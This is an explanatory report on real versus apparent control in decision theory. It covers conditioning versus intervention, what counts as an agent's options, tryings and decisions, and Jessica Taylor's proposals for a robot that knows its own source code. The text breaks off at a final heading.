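# Real and imaginary control in an agent's belief that it chooses its actions

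## What it means to control an action and to believe that one does

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure what will follow from them. Its models begin with a list of actions the agent could take, so an agent that reasons this way must believe that several actions are open to it and expect something to depend on which one it takes. People believe this about themselves whenever they weigh a choice, and they are mostly right. But a person can believe she controls something when she doesn't, as when she presses a button that isn't connected to anything, and she can also influence something without knowing it. Philosophers have encountered this difference between having control and believing one has it in the debate about free will, and psychologists in the study of fear and motivation. Researchers who build formal models of agents have encountered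 it in programs that reason about themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent broadly as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard theory among philosophers, an event is an intentional action only if desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way, but other philosophers hold that some simple creatures act without representing anything. In this report, an agent is anything that receives observations, holds beliefs and takes actions, so it may be a person or a program.

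The agent's policy is the function from everything it has observed to the action it takes. If the agent is a program, its source code carries out the policy, and two quite different programs can carry out the same policy. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes all later states. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so an agent with credence 0.6 in rain thinks rain slightly more likely than not. To find an action's expected utility, the agent puts a number on how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies that number by its credence that the outcome will follow, and adds up the products. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a formal account of intention, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe the agent's task as choosing the policy with the highest expected utility.

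The words "will follow" have two readings, though, and a barometer is the usual way to tell them apart.

### Seeing the needle and setting it

Low air pressure brings storms and also moves the needle of a barometer, but the needle has no effect on the weather. Suppose, with invented figures, that pressure is low on 30% of days, and that storms come on 80% of those days and 10% of the rest. Suppose also that the needle points to "low" on 90% of low-pressure days and, by error, on 10% of the rest. Storms then come on 31% of all days, but on 66% of the days when the needle points to "low" and 13% of the days when it points to "high". Anyone who reads the barometer therefore learns a good deal about the chance of a storm.

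If someone instead sets the needle by hand each morning according to a coin toss, its position has no connection with the pressure. Storms then come on 31% of the days when the needle is set to low and 31% of the days when it is set to high.

Reading the needle is an example of conditioning, which means updating one's beliefs on learning that a variable has a certain value, without cutting the variable off from its causes. The resulting probability is P(Y | X=x), the probability of X=x and Y together divided by the probability of X=x. Setting the needle is an intervention, which fixes a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the resulting probability as P(Y | do(X=x)). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that a causal model in Pearl's framework is a set of equations, each of which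 stands for a separate mechanism. An intervention replaces the equation for X with X=x and leaves the other equations alone. Pressure then no longer drives the needle, so P(storm | do(needle=low)) equals P(storm).

A variable has causal control over an outcome, whatever anyone believes, if setting the variable from outside would change the outcome or its probability. Omissions count too, so a gardener's failure to water a plant controls whether it dies, because watering it would have kept it alive. Control also depends on circumstances. A brake pedal that controls a car's speed on a dry road may not do so on ice.

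An agent can freely do something a hundred times and see the hoped-for result every time without having any influence on it. Free action is therefore not enough to define control, although such a definition would be closer to how control feels. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed roughly this in 1993, when they said that A causes B just in case bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an experimenter can look at the pressure and freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match it. The needle's position still goes together with storms, but it doesn't cause them. Or she can give patients a useless drug, and they recover because being given it has a placebo effect. A proper intervention on X therefore has to meet stricter conditions: it alone fixes X, it affects Y, if at all, only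 through X, it does not result from something that affects Y by another route, and it leaves Y's other causes as they were. Most of what people do in ordinary life fails at least one of these conditions.

The definition of control still applies if determinism is true. In Ward and colleagues' models, a policy and a setting of the background conditions together determine the value of every variable, yet one can still replace an equation and work out what would have happened. A thermostat in a deterministic universe controls the boiler. It is harder to say whether an agent in that universe has more than one action open to it, because the answer depends on what "open" means.

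### From decision to act, from act to outcome

Control depends on two links, and either can fail. The first runs from the decision to the act, as when deciding to raise an arm raises it. The second runs from the act to the outcome, as when the raised arm stops a taxi. The first link can fail alone, as when a patient under local anaesthetic decides to lift an arm and it does not move, although raising it would have brought the nurse. The second can also fail alone, as when a visitor presses a doorbell as she meant to but its battery is flat. One can test the first link by setting the decision and watching the act, and the second by setting the act and watching the outcome.

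Psychologists have drawn much the same distinction between beliefs. Bandura's *Self-efficacy* (1977), which presents a theory of how therapy changes fearful behaviour, distinguishes the conviction that one can carry out an act (an efficacy expectation) from the estimate that the act will lead to a certain result (an outcome expectancy). Believing that an act would work does not motivate someone who seriously doubts that she can perform it. Bandura thought this explained why earlier studies, which had mostly measured patients' hopes of a good result, predicted so poorly how much their behaviour would change.

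Both of Bandura's terms refer to beliefs, and a confident patient can be wrong about either link. Skinner (1996) therefore separates objective control from subjective control in *A guide to constructs of control*, an attempt to organize more than 100 terms from the psychological literature. Skinner also distinguishes the agents, means and ends of control, which gives the same two links, from agent to means and from means to ends.

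### The content of the belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) observes that a citizen who votes for one candidate has hardly made a choice unless she could have voted for the other had she wanted to. Voters take for granted that they could have. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) tries to spell out what they are assuming, and begins with a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. The hiker tells a companion that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that he cannot yet tell which it will be. He knows of nothing that will cause him to take one or the other.

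Kapitan infers from this that an agent regards an act as open only if she presumes that she would do it if and only if she chose to. He calls this belief in the link from decision to act a "presumption of efficacy". It may be unconscious or false. For example, she may believe she can take any of several paths when one is under water round the first bend.

Openness requires efficacy, but the agent must also regard the act as not yet settled. Another of Kapitan's characters, Nadia, believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she also believes that her dislike of the taste and her fear of a rash will cause her not to choose it, so she no longer regards chocolate as an option.

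*Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* repeats Dana Nelkin's remark that the need for a belief in freedom is a rare point of agreement in the free will debate. Philosophers disagree, however, about what that belief amounts to and how unsettled the agent must take her choice to be. Richard Taylor held that a deliberator must suppose that nothing in the past has determined her choice. On his view, every determinist who deliberates contradicts herself. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, defends Derk Pereboom's weaker reading. The agent must not be certain that she will do the act, or certain that she will not, and she must not believe that doing it conflicts with anything she treats as settled. She must also believe that if she came to judge the act best, she would, under normal conditions, do it on that basis.

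An example from Peter van Inwagen motivates the requirement about judging best. A person in a room with two doors believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. She is uncertain about both, yet it makes little sense for her to deliberate about which door to leave by, because she believes that one of them wouldn't open if she chose it. Deliberation makes more sense for a determinist at a fork in a path. She thinks that the past allows her only one of the two paths, but she can also think that she will take whichever one she judges best.

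This seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but its drawback is that openness becomes largely a matter of what the agent does not know. An agent can hardly be wrong about whether she is uncertain, though on Pereboom's conditions she can be wrong in believing that her judgement will result in the act.

List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues that choice requires real alternatives, not only ignorance of what one will do. If just one option were ever possible, advice about which option is rational would be either trivial or advice to do the impossible. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom List quotes, agrees that rational choice needs the idea of free will but calls free will an illusion. List replies that we have reason to accept an assumption when the best explanations of human behaviour cannot do without it. This may hold for people in general, but it does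 not guarantee that every option a particular agent considers is available to that agent, and people do count on options they lack.

Believing that one's options are open is only half of believing that one has control. The other half is believing that the outcome depends on which option one takes. A hiker who thinks that two paths reach the same inn, equally soon and through equally pleasant woods, has two options but nothing to deliberate about.

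Apparent control is the control an agent believes it has, whether or not it has it. Ward and colleagues' work allows an exact comparison between apparent and real control, because the kind of causal model they use can be read either as the agent's subjective model of the world or as an objective one. An agent has apparent control over an outcome if setting its action changes the outcome in the subjective model, and causal control if setting its action changes the outcome in the objective model. The two models can differ without the agent knowing. In an old example that Ward and colleagues borrow, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis's subjective model includes the pedestrian and his uncle as two separate people, although they are the same person in the objective model.

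Imaginary control is apparent control that is not real by a stated test. The phrase comes from an online exchange about a robot that has read its own source code. The test must be stated because the same belief can pass one test and fail another. For example, a driver may believe that she can turn left or right at a junction. Her belief passes if the test is to set the steering wheel from outside and watch the car. But if determinism is true, it fails a test that requires the past to have left both turns possible.

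### Four ways for belief and fact to combine

An agent may or may not control a given outcome, as tested by intervention, and may or may not believe that it does.

| | The agent's act affects the outcome | The agent's act does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes that it does | A driver steering a car | A child in the back seat with a toy steering wheel |
| The agent does not believe that it does | A forecaster whose forecasts move the market | A spectator watching a match on television |

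A driver who believes she controls her car is right, because the car turns when she turns the wheel. A spectator hoping for a goal is also right when he believes that his hoping has no effect on the game.

The child can see the bends coming as well as her father can, and she turns her toy wheel left whenever the car is about to go left. If she never misses a bend, her wheel predicts the car's path better than the barometer predicts storms, and for the same reason, which is that the two events have a common cause. Here, the bend in the road causes both her turn and the car's. Her decisions control the toy wheel, but the toy wheel isn't connected to the car. She will believe she is steering the car as long as she steers sensibly, and will stop believing it the first time she steers left on a straight road.

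Suppose a forecaster announces each Monday where she thinks share prices are heading. She believes she is only describing the market, but fund managers read her forecasts and trade on them. She could find out whether her forecasts move prices by publishing random ones for a few months and checking whether prices follow them. Because of her mistake, she misses a chance to influence prices, and she also credits her skill for some forecasts that come true only because she made them.

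Control also comes in degrees, which the table doesn't show. An agent may have some control but imagine that it has more, for example by believing that an act raises the chance of success from 20% to 80% when the act raises it only to 30%.

### Three questions to ask of each case

The same three questions apply to each case below: what the agent believes about its control, where that belief enters its calculation, and what would show the belief to be false.

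A picnicker sees a barometer reading low and believes that pushing the needle to high will improve the afternoon's weather. She can move the needle, as she believes, but moving it does not change the weather.

Her belief enters the calculation as a probability. Suppose she values a dry afternoon at 10 and a storm at 0, and subtracts 1 for the bother of pushing the needle. Afternoons are dry on 87% of the days when an untouched needle points to high, so she values pushing at 8.7 minus 1, or 7.7. Only 34% of days with a low reading stay dry, so she values leaving the needle alone at 3.4, and she pushes. But the low reading means that the pressure is probably low, and moving the needle doesn't change the pressure. The chance of a dry afternoon stays at 34%, so pushing is worth 3.4 minus 1, or 2.4. Her arithmetic is correct, but she used the probability of a dry afternoon given a high reading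 (a conditional probability) when she needed the probability of a dry afternoon if she pushes the needle to high (an interventional one).

A belief in control may also determine which actions the agent considers as options. The belief may appear in an act credence, which is the agent's credence that it will take an action it is now deciding about, or in the "if I do this" with which the agent starts to reason about each option.

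The picnicker could learn that the belief is false by setting the needle by coin toss for a month, and the child could learn it on a straight road. Both can try the act again and compare the results. An agent that faces its choice only once never sees what the other action would have led to, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the agent works or a second run of the same program with the action changed.

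## A person who believes she has an option that she lacks

A woman has a flight to catch. She thinks she can either take the train to the airport or walk, which would make her miss the flight. She does not know that the trains have stopped running today, or that her neighbour is about to drive to the airport and would take her if she knocked on his door. She believes she can walk or take the train, but her actual options are to walk or ride with her neighbour.

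Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, poses the puzzle in general form. An agent believes that her options are A and B, but they are really A and C, and both B and C have higher expected utility than A. Decision theory is supposed to identify what makes sense given the agent's beliefs, so it should not recommend C, which she does not know she can do. It should not recommend B either, because she cannot do it.

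Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, uses a similar case with three levers to reject the view that only the acts a person can perform, and knows she can perform, should count. In the traveller's case, that view leaves only A, so it implies that she should walk. But walking is clearly a bad choice, since she believes she can do better and she really can.

Philosophers have written much more about how to rank options than about what makes something an option. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, still describes work on the second question as scarce.

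### What a person can do

Schwarz begins by distinguishing senses of "can". In one sense, a pianist can play the piano even when there is no piano in the room. In another, nobody in a deterministic world can do anything except what she does. Neither sense is much use for decision theory. The relevant sense concerns whether what a person does depends on her beliefs and desires. Whether a hiker turns left at a junction depends on them, but someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks or wants.

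Schwarz says that a person can do something if some available decision would bring it about. A decision is "available" if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it. If the definition left out decisions and required only that some change in her state of mind would make her do the thing, it would imply that she can believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because a change in her beliefs would bring that about. But nobody can believe such a thing at will.

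By this definition the traveller cannot take the train, because no decision of hers would put her on one. She can go by car, since she would decide to knock if she believed her neighbour was leaving for the airport. The definition is vague in some cases. Schwarz wonders, for example, whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation in the desires of someone terrified of spiders.

Schwarz then sets two conditions on a list of options. The first, Ability, requires that a person can make each option on the list true. Without it, the theory might imply that a hiker is irrational to turn left when she would much rather fly. The second, Cover, requires that for anything she can make true, the list contains an option that would make it true if she chose it. A list for the junction that included only the left-hand path would fail this condition.

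Ability removes the train from the traveller's list of options, and Cover requires the list to include something that would get her into the car. But if that option is described as "go to the airport by car", decision theory will recommend it, because going by car would get her there in time. The solution is to describe the act differently. In Schwarz's example, a walker finds a shrub that bears either blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries, and they are in fact blueberries. If "eat a blueberry" were one of her options, its expected utility would leave out the risk of poisoning, and it could have the highest expected utility even if she were nearly sure that the berries were tutsan. Her option is to eat a berry from this shrub, whatever kind it is.

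In the same way, the traveller has the option of knocking on her neighbour's door, which she expects to be a waste of time. She can also set off for the station, which is the sensible thing to do given what she believes. So decision theory can recommend setting off for the station without recommending either the train or the car.

It is less clear where this redescription should stop. The traveller may also doubt whether she can reach the station, and someone with a bad leg may doubt whether she can reach her own front door.

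### A button and an arm that may not move

Suppose a woman wakes up after an operation that may have paralysed her right arm. There is a button beside her hand, and pressing it would be worth 100 to her. Trying to press it takes effort that she values at −10, whether or not the arm moves, and doing nothing is worth 0. She has a credence of 0.9 that the arm will move if she tries.

Trying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, so she tries. But her arm is paralysed, and she gets −10. Her choice was rational because trying had the higher expected utility given her beliefs. If we set her decision and watch the arm, it stays still whatever she decides, so her control over the button was imaginary. Only the link from her decision to the act had failed, since pressing the button would still have produced the reward.

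The calculation represents her belief in her control as the probability that the arm will move if she tries. If the option were "press the button" itself, the calculation would not include this belief, as the following figures show.

| Credence that the arm will move | Value of trying to press | Value of pressing, if that were the option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 90 |
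| 0.05 | −5 | 90 |

Hedden (2012) points out in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that the probability that someone tries and fails to do a thing, given that she does it, is zero, so the right-hand column never changes. Mullen makes the same point with two levers that each deliver $100, one of which has an even chance of jamming. If pulling each lever were an option, the two would have equal expected utility, but anyone would pull the one that can't jam.

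Schwarz describes a stranger consequence, which doesn't involve the button. Suppose the woman values paralysis at −1,000. With a 10% risk of paralysis, leaving her arm alone is worth −100. If raising the arm were an option, it would be worth 0, because someone who raises her arm doesn't have a paralysed one. She would then have a strong reason to raise her arm in order not to be paralysed. This resembles the mistake of pushing a barometer's needle to improve the weather, but replacing conditioning with intervention doesn't help here, because raising the arm is logically incompatible with its being paralysed. The mistake disappears only if her option is to try to raise her arm, because trying leaves the risk at 10%.

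The woman can't get the figure of 0.9 by looking at the button. Schwarz observes in *The Mystery of Agency* that a door knob looks just as easy to grasp after a failed operation as after a successful one, so the button's appearance tells her nothing about her arm. Schwarz thinks that people mostly learn what they can do by trial and error, and then expect the pattern to continue. The operation gives her good reason to doubt that it will, so she would do better to ask how often the surgeon's patients recover the use of their arms.

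Or she could just try, which would settle the matter in a second. But if her credence were below 0.1 and she weighed only the benefit of pressing the button against the effort of trying, trying would not seem worth it. She might then lie next to the button and never learn that her arm works.

### Tryings and decisions

This woman seems to choose whether to try, and trying is a real event even when it fails. In an example of Mullen's, Mary secretly straps down Benny's arm and asks him to raise it. The nerves to his arm fire, the muscles contract a little, and a moment later he is surprised that his arm hasn't risen. Mullen favours an account of trying on which the firing and contracting were Benny's trying.

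Several decision theorists, including Howard Sobel and James Joyce, have held that options are inner acts of roughly this kind. Hedden argues that they are decisions. His main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She could ford it, though she seriously doubts that she could. Her double, Twin Jane, has the same beliefs and desires but would not get across. If their options were the things they could actually do, Jane ought to ford the creek and Twin Jane ought to go home, but neither could tell which she ought to do. Hedden concludes that people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Both women can decide to ford the creek, even though only Jane would succeed.

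Hedden adds that decisions sometimes have consequences of their own. For example, a man might believe that God punishes people who decide to skip church but not people who oversleep. If staying at home were an option, it might look quite safe to him, because he might think he would most likely do it by oversleeping. But he believes God would punish him for deciding to stay at home.

The main objection is that something can block a decision just as paralysis can block a movement. Philosophers usually illustrate this with a demon, adapted from a 1969 paper by Harry Frankfurt, who watches a person's brain and intervenes if she is about to make a certain decision. Mullen gives more ordinary examples, such as a smoker who is unable to decide to quit and doesn't know it. Hedden replies that if a demon is waiting to block the decision that looks best, there is nothing the person ought to do, because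 she can't make that decision and all the others look worse to her.

Koon (2020) challenges this reply in *Options Must Be External*. A man with some savings can invest them, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would redirect his thoughts if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He still ought to invest. Hedden later said that only a demon who blocks the decision that looks best frees a person from the demands of rationality, so Koon replaces the angel with an imp who blocks investing. Even then, it would surely be irrational for the man to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets.

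Koon also argues that Hedden's requirement would leave nobody with any options. For any person at any moment, there could be someone in the same state of mind whom a bus is about to kill. That person has no time to decide anything, so she has no options. If people in the same state of mind always have the same options, then nobody has any. Koon concludes that a person's options depend partly on the world outside her mind, and proposes that they are detailed combinations of small bodily movements.

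The argument refutes the claim that the mind alone fixes a person's options, but it is weaker against the more modest idea that people choose among attempts. Koon's alternative also has an awkward result for the woman with the paralysed arm. Moving the arm is not one of her options, so she ought to do the best of the other things she can do, even if trying to move it looks better to her. Koon accepts that such advice will be poor whenever people are mistaken about their options, but argues that no theory can prevent this, because nobody has infallible beliefs about the next second.

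Holguín and Lederman (2024) defend tryings in a different way in *Trying without fail*. They argue that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it. If they are right, trying to try can't fail in the way that trying to press a button can. But this doesn't help someone whom a demon stops before she tries anything.

Tryings and decisions also seem too coarse to satisfy Cover. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey described an experienced marksman who adjusts his hold on the rifle to suit the wind and the quality of the gun. He is in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different ways of tensing his joints, and many of them count as trying to hit the target. Suppose we instead listed a decision to tense his joints in one exact way, described in full. Schwarz points out that someone could then offer him a prize for making that decision, and he would count as irrational if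 he didn't win it, even though he has no idea which of his decisions fits the description.

### Gambles over acts

Jeffrey's own answer was that a choice need not make a person certain of anything she will do. On this view, an option is a set of probabilities over acts. When the woman chooses to go for the button, she chooses a gamble in which her arm moves with probability 0.9 and stays still with probability 0.1, so her doubt about the arm is part of the option.

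Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about this, but objects that it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. Imagine a robot that wants to move left and gives a probability of 0.2 to being stopped by a glass wall or a slippery floor. Its option is to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. If it then learns that the floor is probably slippery, the figures might change to 0.5 and 0.5. It would send its motors the same signal in both cases, so it needs a way to work out which gamble the signal now amounts to. Its designers could build in a fixed formula for this, but then the robot couldn't learn from experience that the formula was wrong.

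### Virtual options

To fill the gap in Jeffrey's account, Schwarz proposes giving the robot a label, X\*, for a certain motor signal, X. No statement about the world follows from the label, not even "I move left" or "current flows down the red wire", but the robot can attach probabilities to it. When the robot chooses X\*, it becomes certain of X\* and its motors receive signal X. By choosing X\* many times and observing what happens, it learns that it usually moves left, but often doesn't when the floor is slippery.

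Schwarz suggests modelling human choice in the same way, and calls these labels "virtual" option propositions. The woman in the hospital bed has a label for the decision that normally moves her arm towards the button. Given that label, her probability that the arm will move is 0.9, so choosing it is worth 80, as before. Jeffrey's gamble of 0.9 and 0.1 follows from what she has learned about the label. The marksman can have thousands of labels without being able to describe what his joints are doing. None of these people has to become certain of any fact about the world merely by making a choice.

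One objection is that we can't invent propositions whenever a theory needs them. Schwarz is willing to drop the word "proposition", as long as the labels can have probabilities. The demon is a more serious problem. If he is waiting to stop a hiker from deciding to turn left, she still has a label for that decision, so her list includes an option she lacks and Ability fails again. Schwarz replies by restricting decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, but he admits that this saves Ability only by excluding possible counterexamples.

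The restriction may exclude more people than it seems to. A hiker who merely suspects that there is a demon has a good reason not to decide to turn left. But the demon would strike before she made the decision, so the probability that he strikes her, given that she decides to turn left, is zero. The calculation therefore leaves out the threat, much as it left out the risk of paralysis when raising an arm counted as an option. Schwarz mentions this difficulty in a footnote but doesn't solve it. Mullen tries to solve it by adding to the list the conditional that if she were able to decide to turn left, she would.

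Mullen also changes the rule for choosing, so that a person ought to do as much as she can of her best option. If pressing the button were the woman's best option and her arm were paralysed, she ought to try to press it. If she couldn't even decide to press it, there would be nothing she ought to do. This rule is sensible for the paralysed arm, but it has the same weakness as Hedden's reply about the demon. The man whose imp won't let him invest should still keep out of the woodchipper. Mullen can say so only by adding, as the thesis does provisionally, that people ought not to take any option that is worse than another on their list. That addition also forbids the lottery tickets, so it gives the man no reason to prefer them to the woodchipper.

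### Where doubt has to stop

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz gives a reason for leaving doubts about the labels out of the model. A robot that could doubt whether it was able to choose X\* would need the further option of trying to choose X\*, and it could have the same doubt about that option. It is simpler to build a robot that takes all its labels for granted. Schwarz admits that this robot would have a partly false picture of itself, because its choices would seem to be always available and to come from outside the causal order. Schwarz regards the picture as a useful fiction and suspects that people rely on it too.

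This seems right about the link from decision to act. An agent can doubt almost any part of that link, and any such doubt belongs in the calculation as a probability. The woman did this with her arm, so she could be wrong about it and still choose well. But her deliberation has to start from some list of things to choose, and her belief that she can choose them, which she holds simply by having them on the list, has no probability attached to it.

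Mistakes about the list are also harder to discover. The woman finds out about her arm as soon as she tries to move it. If the imp secretly turned the man's thoughts from investing to lottery tickets, he would have no failed attempt to notice, and he would probably think he had changed his mind.

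## A robot that has read its own source code

The man whose imp kept him from investing would probably never find out that he couldn't have invested. A robot with a copy of its own program can find out something similar about every choice it makes by running the program again.

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), Jessica Taylor, who writes on the theory of artificial agents, describes a robot that studies physics, discovers that it is a machine running a deterministic program, and learns its source code, which she calls "A". The robot also believes that it has free will, by which Taylor means only that, from its own perspective, it can choose one of several actions. Given a choice between X and Y, it does X. Later it repeatedly simulates A with the observations it had received up to the moment of choice, and A outputs X every time.

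This is no surprise, but it creates a problem for the robot's belief at the time that it could have done Y. If it could have done Y, then there is a possible world with the same laws of physics in which it does. In that world it still has code A and has received the same observations, so A must output Y when given them. But computation fixes A's output for a given input, just as it fixes the product of 17 and 23, so the output can't vary from one world to another. The robot is trying to imagine a world in which A outputs X and also outputs Y instead of X. That is a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

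An imagined world of this kind is a logical counterfactual. An ordinary counterfactual, such as "If it had rained, the players would have gone home," only requires us to imagine different weather, not different arithmetic.

### Pushing the robot is not enough

Suppose X is taking a left-hand path with a reward of 10, and Y is taking a right-hand path with a reward of 5. An engineer could push the robot to the right at the fork, and it would then receive 5. So the path does control the reward, as the robot believed. The push involves no contradiction, but it bypasses the program A, which still outputs "left". The robot believed it could have gone right by deciding to, and its deciding consists of running A.

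Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, raise the same difficulty for any deterministic agent. Such an agent will select exactly one action, so it is unclear which others it "could have taken" and what would happen if it did. They argue that to evaluate an action, one should change the output of the agent's algorithm and not merely the movement of its hardware. Suppose a technician ran the robot's algorithm, A, yesterday on the same observations and sealed the result, "left", in an envelope. If the engineer pushes the robot to the right, the note still reads "left", but if A had output "right", the note would have read "right" as well. An agent that overlooks this will misjudge situations in which other people act on predictions of its choice. Soares and Fallenstein thought the idea promising but could not point to a fully satisfactory way to make it exact.

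The idea is attractive because a program, unlike a body, has an exact description. In a discussion that DiGiovanni started in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, one participant suggests that if an AI knows its own source code S, the consequences of its doing X could be whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". The participant doesn't see how to define the consequences physically, because no AI could know every physical detail of itself. DiGiovanni is not persuaded that agents should regard themselves as algorithms, since an algorithm may be only our abstract description of a physical process. The participant also admits they don't know how to apply the definition to humans, who have never seen their own code. The definition doesn't help the robot at the fork either, because "A outputs right" is provably false, so everything follows from it, including a reward of 5 and a reward of a million.

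Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that people reason fairly well about impossible suppositions. They also think an agent needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output. Taylor is less hopeful. She thinks one can reason about an incoherent world only until the contradiction turns up, so a robot with a faster computer would have to stop sooner. That would be odd in a theory of rational choice, because more thinking ought to help.

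One reader of Taylor's post objected that a supposition isn't incoherent just because it conflicts with what happened. This is true of the rain and the players. Taylor answered that the robot's case is different because the contradiction arises inside the imagined world. Anyone who can compute can deduce that A outputs "left" without observing the real robot.

### Counterfactual nonrealism

Taylor offers two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. One, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had gone right. There is only the sequence of actions it takes and the sequence of observations it receives. The robot's options are open only in the sense that, at the fork, it does not know what A will output, so both paths are possible as far as it can tell.

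The robot still needs a way to choose, and Taylor suggests using material conditionals. The material conditional "if I go right, I will get 5" is false only if the robot goes right and gets something else. The robot looks for conditionals it can establish while still uncertain of its act, and takes the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility. It knows the layout of the paths, so it establishes that it will get 10 if it goes left and 5 if it goes right, and it goes left. Taylor develops this rule in *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, where the agent considers what its decision implies according to its own beliefs.

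The conditionals are useful only while the robot doesn't know which path it will take. Once it has simulated A and knows that A outputs "left", "if I went right, I got 5" is still true, but only because the robot did not go right. "If I went right, I got a million" and "if I went right, the fork caught fire" are true for the same reason.

On this account, the later simulation does not show that the robot was wrong. It believed that it might go either way in the sense that it couldn't yet tell which way it would go, and that belief was true. This is close to Pereboom's view of deliberation, in which openness depends mostly on what the agent does not know. The robot could still be wrong about the paths, which one could check by pushing it to the right and counting its reward.

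Abram Demski, a researcher who replied to Taylor at length, accepts that nonrealism is a possible position but thinks material conditionals express it badly. He would use conditional probabilities instead. The two differ even when the robot is uncertain which way it will go. If it is 99% sure that it will go left, it must be at least 99% sure of the material conditional "if I go right, I will find a million", because that conditional is true whenever it goes left. But its probability of finding a million given that it goes right can be close to zero, as it should be.

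Conditional probability has its own problem, though, which Soares and Fallenstein also describe. If the robot is certain that it will go left, calculating the probability of any outcome given that it goes right requires dividing zero by zero. Demski avoids this by treating conditional probabilities as basic, so the robot can assign probabilities conditional on going right even when it is certain that it won't.

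Taylor worries more about relativism. Suppose an engineer with a faster computer has simulated A before the robot reaches the fork. For the robot, both paths are still possible, but for the engineer only the left one is, so all conditionals about the right-hand path are already vacuous for her. To say that the robot chose well, she has to compare the 10 it received with what it would have received on the right, and nonrealism doesn't allow that comparison. Another reader replied that the relativism isn't serious, because the agent that knows more is more right. But the engineer knows more than the robot, and her extra knowledge prevents her from assessing its choice. She could evaluate the conditionals using only what the robot knew at the time. That would let her judge whether the robot reasoned sensibly, though not whether the other path would have been better.

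If a robot becomes certain of what it will do before it has finished choosing, it can also be misled by a conditional about the other path that is true only because the robot won't take that path.

The other drawback is inconsistency over time. Taylor thinks nonrealism goes most naturally with timeless decision theory, in which an agent updates on everything it has observed and then considers what its action implies. This theory has trouble with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 10,000, but only if it has predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the agent should want to be one that pays, because its average gain would be 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. But once the coin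 lands heads, the agent knows that it will lose 100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses, so it refuses, even though it would have chosen a policy of paying before the toss.

### A different act means a different program

Taylor's other proposal keeps the fact about what would have happened but changes what the robot should imagine. A program carries out exactly one policy. If the robot had gone right after reading that its code was A, it would have had a different policy, and so would have been running a different program, say B. But if it had been running B, it would not have read that its code was A.

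Taylor concludes that the puzzle rests on a mistake. The robot asks what would have happened if it had read "A" and then gone right, but forgets that if it had acted differently, it would also have read something different. Once it allows for this, it can replace the impossible world with a coherent one, in which a robot with code B reads "B" and does whatever B does after reading that.

The last clause matters because a robot that would go right if it read "A" might not actually go right. Suppose there are three possible programs and robots always read their own code correctly.

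| Program | What it would do after reading "A" | What the robot actually reads | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Go left | "A" | Goes left |
| B | Go right | "B" | Goes right |
| C | Go right | "C" | Goes left |

A robot running C would go right if it read "A", but it never reads "A", so it goes left and earns 10, just as a robot running A does. Evaluating an alternative therefore requires considering the whole policy, including what the robot would do after observations it hasn't made. Taylor calls this approach policy-dependent source code.

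Taylor's proposal gives up an assumption that most people make without noticing. The assumption, which Taylor calls linear interactive causality, is that what an agent has seen by a given time depends only on what it did before that time. If the robot reads its code at nine and reaches the fork at ten, we would normally say that nothing it does at ten can affect what it read at nine. On Taylor's proposal, what it read at nine depends on its policy, which includes what it would do at ten.

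The dependence goes back further than nine o'clock. If the code had been B, the programmers would have typed B, and something would have led them to do so. Taylor accepts this and expects the difference to trace back to another starting condition, random event or law of physics, or to the agent being in a different place in the world. Any alternative action in a deterministic universe requires a different past or different laws, so this isn't peculiar to the robot. But the robot doesn't have causal control over the past, since it would still have read "A" at nine if the engineer pushed it to the right at ten.

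In return, Taylor gets alternatives that remain coherent however long one thinks about them. The engineer with the fast computer can now say that the robot chose well, because she can ask how a robot running B would have done. Policy-dependent source code also gives a better result in counterfactual mugging. Its natural companion is updateless decision theory, in which the agent follows the policy that looks best before it takes account of what it has seen. Such an agent pays the 100. Taylor writes that she had been a nonrealist until very recently, and that these advantages had made her more sympathetic to policy-dependent source code. She admits that giving up the ordinary order of time makes decision problems harder to analyse. She thinks it may be safe to assume that order in simpler settings, but not when an agent is learning its own code.

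### Demski's exception selves

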